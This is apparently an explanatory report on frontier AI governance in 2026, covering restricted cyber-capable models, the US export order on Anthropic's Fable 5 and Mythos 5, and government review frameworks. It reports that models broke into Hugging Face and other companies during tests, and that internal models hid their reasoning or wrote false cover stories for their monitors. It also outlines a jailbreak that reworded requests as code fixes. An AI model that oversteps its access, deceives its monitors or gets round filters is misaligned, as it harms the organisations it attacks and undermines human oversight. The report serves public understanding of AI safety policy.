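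On June 2 Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, after each had met its security requirements. They came from more than 15 countries and from industries including power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would eventually need tools this strong, so even the enlarged programme reached only a tiny fraction. But a longer list of users is also harder to secure. Tech Trenches writes that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

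In the same June post, Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built the highly robust safeguards needed for general release. One week later it released Fable 5 to the public. Readers of the post would not have expected a release so soon, though the classifiers may have been nearly finished and the post already out of date.

Partner access continued alongside the public version. On October 6, Anthropic expanded its programme for verified security professionals to three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into one of them, Specialized Access.

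### OpenAI's three tiers

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". The charge is somewhat plausible, since describing a model as too dangerous to sell is good publicity. But OpenAI soon restricted a model of its own. On May 7, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's newest model that refuses far fewer hacking requests.

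The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* describes three levels of access. The public gets GPT-5.5 with its standard restrictions. Vetted defenders get the same model with relaxed filters, so they can, for example, reproduce a known flaw to patch it. GPT-5.5-Cyber has the fewest restrictions and is for authorised penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. At first OpenAI offered it only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure.

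According to IT Brief, OpenAI's middle tier covers tasks such as analysing malware and checking patches, but still blocks deploying malware, stealing login details and breaking into other people's systems. These limits are necessary because an identity check establishes who a customer is but gives much less information about what they will do.

OpenAI held back less than Anthropic, which kept Mythos Preview from the public. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public two weeks before the Cyber version, and that tests suggested GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs. OpenAI relied on filters to block the worst uses, but the UK AI Security Institute got past them within hours.

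That also reduced what Anthropic's restraint could achieve. Little more than two weeks after Glasswing began, anyone could use a model that was almost as capable, though with filters. In June Anthropic was still predicting that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, although at least one of them was already close.

Access checks then became an ordinary part of OpenAI's releases, including the public release of GPT-5.6 in July. OpenAI had earlier limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the federal government asked it to, according to The Information.

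OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company wanted to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Choosing trustworthy customers would have helped less here than it did with Mythos Preview. A bank with honest staff is unlikely to misuse a model, but the model could still harm the bank by doing things nobody asked for. The later GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheated in Gray Swan's tests.

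### Models at work inside the company

Most checks in a safety framework come before release, but a company can start using a model internally long before then. The model may write code, run experiments or help train its successor. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Staff may also use the model with fewer restrictions than customers have.

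Anthropic's policy covers part of this gap. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks well beyond those it has already analysed publicly. The rule applies only to risks from misalignment and automated research, so it does not cover the risk that an employee uses the model to design a weapon.

The 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that a model is significantly riskier, which can be well after staff start using it. If staff used a new model for three weeks before that determination, and the company then took the full 30 days to publish its analysis, the public would read it 51 days after the model was first used. By then the company could have moved on to another model.

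Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover any internal model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and must review decisions about internal use made since the previous report. Staff have to explain how they made each decision and whether it still looks reasonable. Because this review happens after the fact, it can't prevent a bad decision, though it may improve later ones. OpenAI's framework does require safeguards during development, but only for models at its Critical level, such as Astra.

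Four developers disclosed break-ins by their models between July and September 2026. All of them happened during testing. KTVU gives the dates and most of the details:

| Developer | What its model did | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face with stolen login details and a previously unknown flaw | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI announced its part about a week later, on July 21 |
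| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations | Anthropic searched its test records and disclosed the cases on July 30 |
| Meta | Broke into another company after a setup mistake during tests by the security firm Irregular gave it internet access | Meta confirmed the mistake in early August |
| Google | Broke into three companies in May, guessing passwords at one and finding login details in a public repository for the others | Google disclosed the cases on September 18, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal |

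A check at release would have come too late for any of these incidents. The damage was small, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports no significant consequences so far. Hacking tests are unusually risky because testers ask the model to attack something, so the incidents are a poor guide to how a model behaves when fixing ordinary code. They are better evidence about disclosure, since Google's cases took about four months to become public and did so only after a newspaper asked.

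### Staff who think their models are too dangerous to release

By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies spoke to Axios. They said the models were far more powerful than the public ones, and that staff had found them difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning entirely or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

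The unreleased models are capable. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Some employees believed the control problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pretraining a model to improve security.

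The sources were anonymous, and worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. But the sources had seen the models, which almost nobody else has, and in the replies Mills reports, neither company disputed that the models were hard to control.

Anthropic's argument against internal-only use is sound, although the company has a commercial interest in making it because it sells its models. Keeping a model internal would stop outsiders from jailbreaking it, but the model could still deceive its monitors and influence how the company trains its successors. Customers and most outside researchers would lose the chance to notice problems. The company would also have sole use of the world's most capable AI, which is a separate danger.

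### What Anthropic delayed in November

On November 30, 2026, Amodei described several delays in one essay, and press accounts mixed them up. The essay and the reports that quote it distinguish four measures:

| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment |
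| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | While staff continued testing it | To strengthen monitoring and controls |
| Use of each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable | 14 days after training, as an experiment | To give people time to study it first |

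CyberScoop conflated the first three and reported that Anthropic was delaying a model's release by six weeks. The six weeks actually apply to a model that Anthropic had not yet begun to pretrain. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the essay's paragraph, which makes this clear and adds that no safety or security incident prompted the delay.

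Anthropic is using the delay in training its next model to work on security and alignment. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company has moved dozens of people from training and running models to this work, and is moving well over 100 more. It has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing environments to make its most sensitive weights harder to steal. Smaller research projects are continuing during the delay.

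Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a delay this is. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knew the original November date and will see the day pretraining starts. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would spend the interval on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. The best evidence that the delay is real is Anthropic's stock market filing of October 26, in which the company disclosed that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement there would carry legal risk. The filing also shows that Anthropic had made the decision before it announced in November that it had met its automated research threshold.

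Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. The delay has hardly affected customers so far, since Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 in November and later pretraining will affect only future models. Investors did not seem alarmed either. The company's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay, because MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes that day and index funds had to buy it.

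The 14-day wait addresses the danger of internal use more directly, since it gives staff a chance to catch a model with hidden goals before it influences its successor. Safety and security work is exempt and can start as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei considers the wait a small first step and wants the law to require a much longer one.

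Two weeks is short, about as long as METR had to test Opus 5.5. Anthropic also decides which models "advance the frontier" and which research counts as safety work. The second judgement will often be difficult, because making a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful. Tech Trenches notes that the essay mentions no check on the 14 days and no published log of what the new model worked on.

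Amodei says Anthropic will extend the pretraining delay if he and his colleagues are not satisfied with their progress by January. He has also promised to stop if AI cannot be built safely, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of how Amodei would recognise this.

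## The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic chose all of those delays itself. But in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered it to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. The company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, and Fable 5 stayed off for nineteen days.

### From launch to shutdown

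Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9. The same day, it gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and met no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). People close to the matter said agencies within the Commerce Department had tested and approved Fable 5, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

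The trouble began with researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. They gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then turned its repairs, partly by hand, into scripts that tested the patches. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the research at Anthropic's request and gives this account in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic later said that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) explains that even a plain repair can help an attacker, because the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it.

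Amazon told Anthropic about the finding first. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

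Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., so even on Anthropic's timeline the two sides had more than four hours to reach an agreement. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

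### Why a rule about foreigners affected everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that immediately imposes an export licence requirement on one company. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

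The requirement also applied inside the United States, because export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Anthropic's foreign employees therefore lost access too, possibly including some of the researchers it needed to fix the problem. Lawyers disputed whether export law covers remote use of a model, but Anthropic complied the same evening.

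Under the order, American citizens could have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time. Checking account holders' passports would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that the rule could also cover other companies' coding tools, autonomous agents and any system that passes requests to the models. If an American firm's coding tool sent a request on behalf of a contractor in Canada, Anthropic might see only the American firm's account.

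Nationality was also a poor guide to who was dangerous. Under the order, an American criminal could have kept access while a British hospital lost it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's aim. The order cut off allied governments just when they were supposed to be using the models for cyber defence. But the government had few other tools. The executive order that President Trump had signed ten days earlier set up only a voluntary review of new models and gave officials no way to stop a release.

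### What the government feared

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too, CyberScoop reported in *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

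One official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Anthropic had made a similar head-start argument for Project Glasswing. This argument also gave the administration a reason to leave competitors alone, since an official said their models did not reach Mythos's level.

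Officials also complained about Anthropic's behavior. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours" (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). David Sacks, a former White House chief AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. He believed the jailbreak gave users something that worked as a cyber weapon.

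A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been at a wellness retreat and out of reach. Most of these accounts come from anonymous people with a stake in the dispute, but they agree that the government asked Anthropic to take the models down and that Anthropic argued the finding did not justify removing them.

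In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He said that CAISI, the department's testing body, was responsible for assessing models and that other agencies had not reviewed the order, S&P Global (2026) reported. Only about a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the letter, so any evaluation of Amazon's finding must have been quick. According to Anthropic, CAISI later called even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, which, if true, makes its assessment an odd basis for the order.

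### How Anthropic and security specialists replied

Anthropic replied that Amazon's technique had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known. In later tests, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. At least eight models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Kimi is an open-weight model, so a US order cannot cut off attackers' access to it.

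In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic argued that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be set out in law and based on technical facts. Amodei had called for this power in an essay earlier that month.

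These tests are good evidence that Amazon's demonstration was harmless, but weaker evidence that the technique is, because Amazon's researchers had used simple flaws. The rewording might be more dangerous on difficult code, where only a model as strong as Mythos would find anything. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and Moussouris saw only ordinary defensive work in the research, but neither described testing the technique on harder code.

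Fox Business reported a much more alarming version, in which Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. Moussouris's account of the Amazon research contradicts this, but she believed she was the only outside expert to have read that paper, and it is unclear what the other companies told officials.

On June 14, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, and dozens of other specialists published an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. It soon had 126 signatories, including people from Google, Zoom and Adobe and a former head of responsible AI at the National Security Agency, according to SC Media. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They argued that the order took tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

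The letter had critics too. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security start-up, said its statements contradicted each other and pointed out that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who opposed the order, criticised some signatories for playing down abilities they had previously described as a threat. He has a point, since Anthropic itself had spent two months publicly warning that such models were dangerous.

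Outside experts who supported the government mostly defended its power to act and said less about its evidence. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, set out the government's case that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that a frontier model with both civilian and military uses is exactly what they exist to govern. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also accepted that restrictions on exporting frontier models might sometimes be justified, but he wanted clear rules and doubted the administration's motives.

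### The Pentagon dispute and the question of motive

Warner's doubts arose partly from an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation usually reserved for foreign adversaries. On March 26 a court temporarily blocked parts of this action, according to The National Law Review, and the litigation continued.

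A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the export order. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth undermined that message by writing on X that "every passing day" proved his department right to have thrown Anthropic out. But Hegseth did not issue the order, so his post is better evidence of hostility within the administration than of Lutnick's reasons for it.

A different grievance, about who could use Mythos, has more evidence to support it. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Press reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

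The White House threatened export controls at that point, about two weeks before the order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off the telecommunications firm and did not need the threat. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. The order was also partly a response to suspected access by a China-linked group, according to *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). So Amazon's finding may have triggered a step that some officials already wanted.

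Personal resentment probably played a part as well. An administration official told Axios that Anthropic had "screwed us", and officials objected to Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether she had read the research correctly. But a plan simply to punish Anthropic would not explain why the government lifted the controls in less than three weeks, or why it asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 the same month. The public evidence supports distrust as a contributing cause but does not establish that the Pentagon dispute was one.

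### The settlement

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and they met Commerce officials on Monday, June 15. On June 26 Lutnick allowed the companies and institutions on an approved list to use Mythos 5. A source told Reuters that the list included more than 100 of them (*US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). Foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic could use it too. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

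| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Released to the public | Released to selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | Off for all users | Off for all users |
| June 26 | Still off | Permitted for approved US organisations |
| June 30 | Licence requirement withdrawn | Licence requirement withdrawn |
| July 1 | Back worldwide, with stricter filters | Available only to approved US organisations |

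So the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who was using the models, since it could check a list of organisations but not the anonymous public.

The last row is harder to explain because Lutnick had withdrawn the licence requirement for both models, yet Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its other American and foreign partners. In late July, The National Law Review still described Mythos 5 as limited to approved US institutions, although the UK AI Security Institute tested it that month. Export controls no longer required the remaining limits, so they presumably came from Anthropic's understanding with the government.

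Lutnick's letter of June 30 named three things that Anthropic had agreed to, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*:

1. It would actively look for security risks in the models and deal with them.
2. It would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models.
3. It would tell the government about malicious activity.

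The second promise matters most because it covers models that did not yet exist. The quoted words do not make clear whether the government can delay a launch or only expects to be told about it. The Atlantic Council criticised the private agreement for leaving the next company with no clear guidance.

Anthropic published a more detailed list of commitments. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised to give government testers expanded early access to the models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside them. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, share its threat intelligence reports before publishing them, and provide dedicated research teams and significant computing power for government testing.

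The main technical change was the new classifier, which blocks nearly all uses of Amazon's technique. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. She was too pessimistic about blocking it but right that defenders would be worse off, since Fable 5 now passed some routine coding and debugging to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic also invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks and began setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

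It is unclear how much the classifier influenced the government. Lutnick said only that his department had evaluated the risks "now presented" by the models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found no immediate explanation of which changes persuaded officials. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

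### No agreed answer on narrow jailbreaks

By June 12 Anthropic had completed every step of its own release process and had worked with the government before launch. But it was still unclear how serious a jailbreak must be before a company has to withdraw a model, because Anthropic's safety policy has no threshold for hacking ability and the government had not published a standard.

Without one, the two sides could draw opposite conclusions from the same finding. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials at one stage insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no company knows how to build. The government evidently did not hold OpenAI to that standard in July, when GPT-5.6 went on general release even though UK testers had found universal jailbreaks.

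Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask what standard he had used. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by Representative Sam Liccardo's office, they asked whether the dangerous ability was unique to one model, whether the department had evaluated other models the same way, and what criteria it would use to lift the controls. Anthropic had needed the same information on June 12 to know what fix would be enough.

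The draft severity scale that Anthropic published after the dispute would probably put Amazon's finding at the lowest level, because widely available models could do the same thing. That result suits Anthropic, but Amazon is also helping to write the scale. With such a scale, the government would still have had to decide whether to tolerate the risk, but Friday's argument would at least have been about what the jailbreak let an attacker do rather than whether Anthropic was taking the call seriously enough.

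## US government review of new models since June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which started planning for the government to examine new models before release and gave officials until August 1 to work out the details. Ten days later, the government took the harsher step of ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign users. When OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready before the August deadline, the government still asked it to restrict the release.

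### What Executive Order 14409 provides for

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of reviewing new models. They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department.

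Their first task was to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and to set a threshold on it. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models reach the threshold and become "covered frontier models". The second task was to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model in development is covered
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners"
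3. work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early

Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models.

The order counts the 30-day window back from a model's release to trusted partners, and it sets no limit on how long they can have the model before the public does. Press accounts often describe the window as 30 days before release, which wrongly suggests that the public gets the model next. If the government took all 30 days and the partners then had two weeks, the public would get the model 44 days after the government did, slightly longer than the six-week training delay that Amodei called very substantial. A developer loses less time if it does its own testing during the same weeks.

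The partner stage is meant to help defenders. In the order, Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had the same aim, but the government now helps choose who gets early access.

The test covers only hacking, so a model could be excellent at designing biological viruses and never qualify. Anthropic's safety policy has the opposite gap.

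An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for review, which The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* describes as mandatory and IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* describes as voluntary. Trump scrapped a planned signing on May 21 over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology", according to The Next Web.

It was also unclear whether the agencies could do the work. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. CAISI had more experience with AI models, but the White House was restricting its work. Within days of the signing, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order, according to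 Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI's power.

### GPT-5.6 under restrictions

OpenAI had briefed the government on GPT-5.6 for about a month before the launch, including during Sam Altman's White House meetings in early June. The company knew it might have to stagger the release. It did not expect that the government would approve each customer or that the release would start with only about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. Only those companies got access on June 26.

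OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly than Axios did. It wrote in its announcement that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it had merely sent a list. Records that emerged in October support Axios's version. They include messages in which officials told AI companies which partners the government had cleared for early access, based on customer lists the companies had submitted. The first message is dated June 25, the day before the GPT-5.6 launch, though it may concern Anthropic's Mythos 5, whose re-release the government was also about to allow.

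Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. In its announcement, OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company said it was cooperating because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks. It also said it wanted a repeatable process for later models.

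On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, as Adam Conner notes in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI released the model to the public the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

Officials have not said publicly what they learned in those 13 days. OpenAI had already reported that Sol, the strongest version, found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack without help, which put it below the company's Critical threshold. Neither the government nor OpenAI has published enough to show whether the government found anything worse. If it did, OpenAI presumably had to fix the problem before July 9. Otherwise, the benefit was a short head start for about 20 companies and any others the government approved later.

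### The secret framework

On August 3, a White House official said the framework was complete and had met its deadline (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The White House would not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On August 4, officials showed the final version to a group of invited companies but did not let them scan or photograph it. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described those companies as essentially relying on memory.

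People briefed on the August meetings gave Axios an outline of the contents, which it published in another *Scoop* (2026):

- **Coverage.** A covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework has no clear definition of either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- **Open models.** They are excluded, and nothing in the framework restricts them after release.
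- **Security.** During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
- **Reviewers.** Officials from across the administration take part, rather than one agency.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible. This lets the government avoid testing unfinished models, which outside testers often get, but the developer has less work left to do during the 30 days, so the review delays release by more.

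If the limits on employees' access apply to the developer's own staff, they would be a rare outside check on internal use.

Excluding open models is odd if the aim is to catch dangerous models in time. Nobody can recall published weights, so a review of an open model is useful only before release. The exclusion may matter less in practice, because Chinese developers make many of the strongest open models and would be very unlikely to submit them to the NSA.

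Some people who have read the framework find it just as vague about which models it covers. One of them told Axios that the definition amounted to telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model. That may be enough for the three or four largest developers, but smaller companies have more reason to worry. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports fears that firms without a briefing will not volunteer because they know too little about the process. Semafor's *View* cites a Politico report that the government would review only top-tier American products and exempt cheaper ones.

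Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on September 1. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that Trump's order makes only the hacking test classified. A White House spokesperson had seemed to accept publicly that some of the material was unclassified, saying "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

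The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of October 30, it withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that came with the letter:

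| Record | Length | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 pages | July 31 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, which the government cites on its legal authority | 7 pages | May 24 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about partners cleared for early access | 46 pages | June 25 to September 17 |

The government argued that releasing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security". It relied partly on an exemption for classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's remark unless the framework contains classified passages or officials classified it later. The index shows that the framework is seven pages long and that officials were still clearing partners weeks after they finished it.

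### Releases since August

GPT-5.6 is the only model whose public release is known to have been delayed by a government request. The table includes the main releases since then.

| Release in 2026 | Known part played by the US government | Who got it at first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, June 26 | Asked for a limited release and approved the partners | About 20 companies, then the public after 13 days |
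| Claude Mythos 5.1, early September | Worked with Anthropic on widening access gradually | Selected US organisations |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Reviewed the model | Some cybersecurity customers, then other paying customers |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, September 22 | Asked the companies to keep them from UK AISI until US tests were done | General customers |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 9 | None reported | The public for Fable, approved applicants for Mythos |
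| GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 | None reported | General customers |

Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News. That description is much more positive than "bad news". The process may have improved, or OpenAI may have learned to expect it. OpenAI also has a reason to be polite, because it will soon need the same officials to review its next model.

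The clearest restrictions on OpenAI's models since August came from OpenAI itself. It staggered Astra's release too, but gave its own safety reasons. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that at this level of capability "safety has to become our top priority". OpenAI also stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own researchers' concerns.

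There is no public evidence that the government has refused a release or made a company change a model since August. This offers limited reassurance because companies have no duty to disclose whether they took part in a review or what it found, CBS News reports. They also rarely announce launch dates far in advance, so if officials asked for two more weeks and the company agreed, outsiders would not know that the launch had been delayed.

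The NSA may also want access to more models than the order covers. Its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

Neither the order nor the framework, as described so far, deals with models that misbehave during a company's own tests, as several did over the summer. The administration responded to that problem with a second voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia,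 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI.

The accord is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control that each company agreed to:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, and prevent them from getting into systems they should not reach.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and fixes problems.
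3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the team and the auditor and receives their reports.

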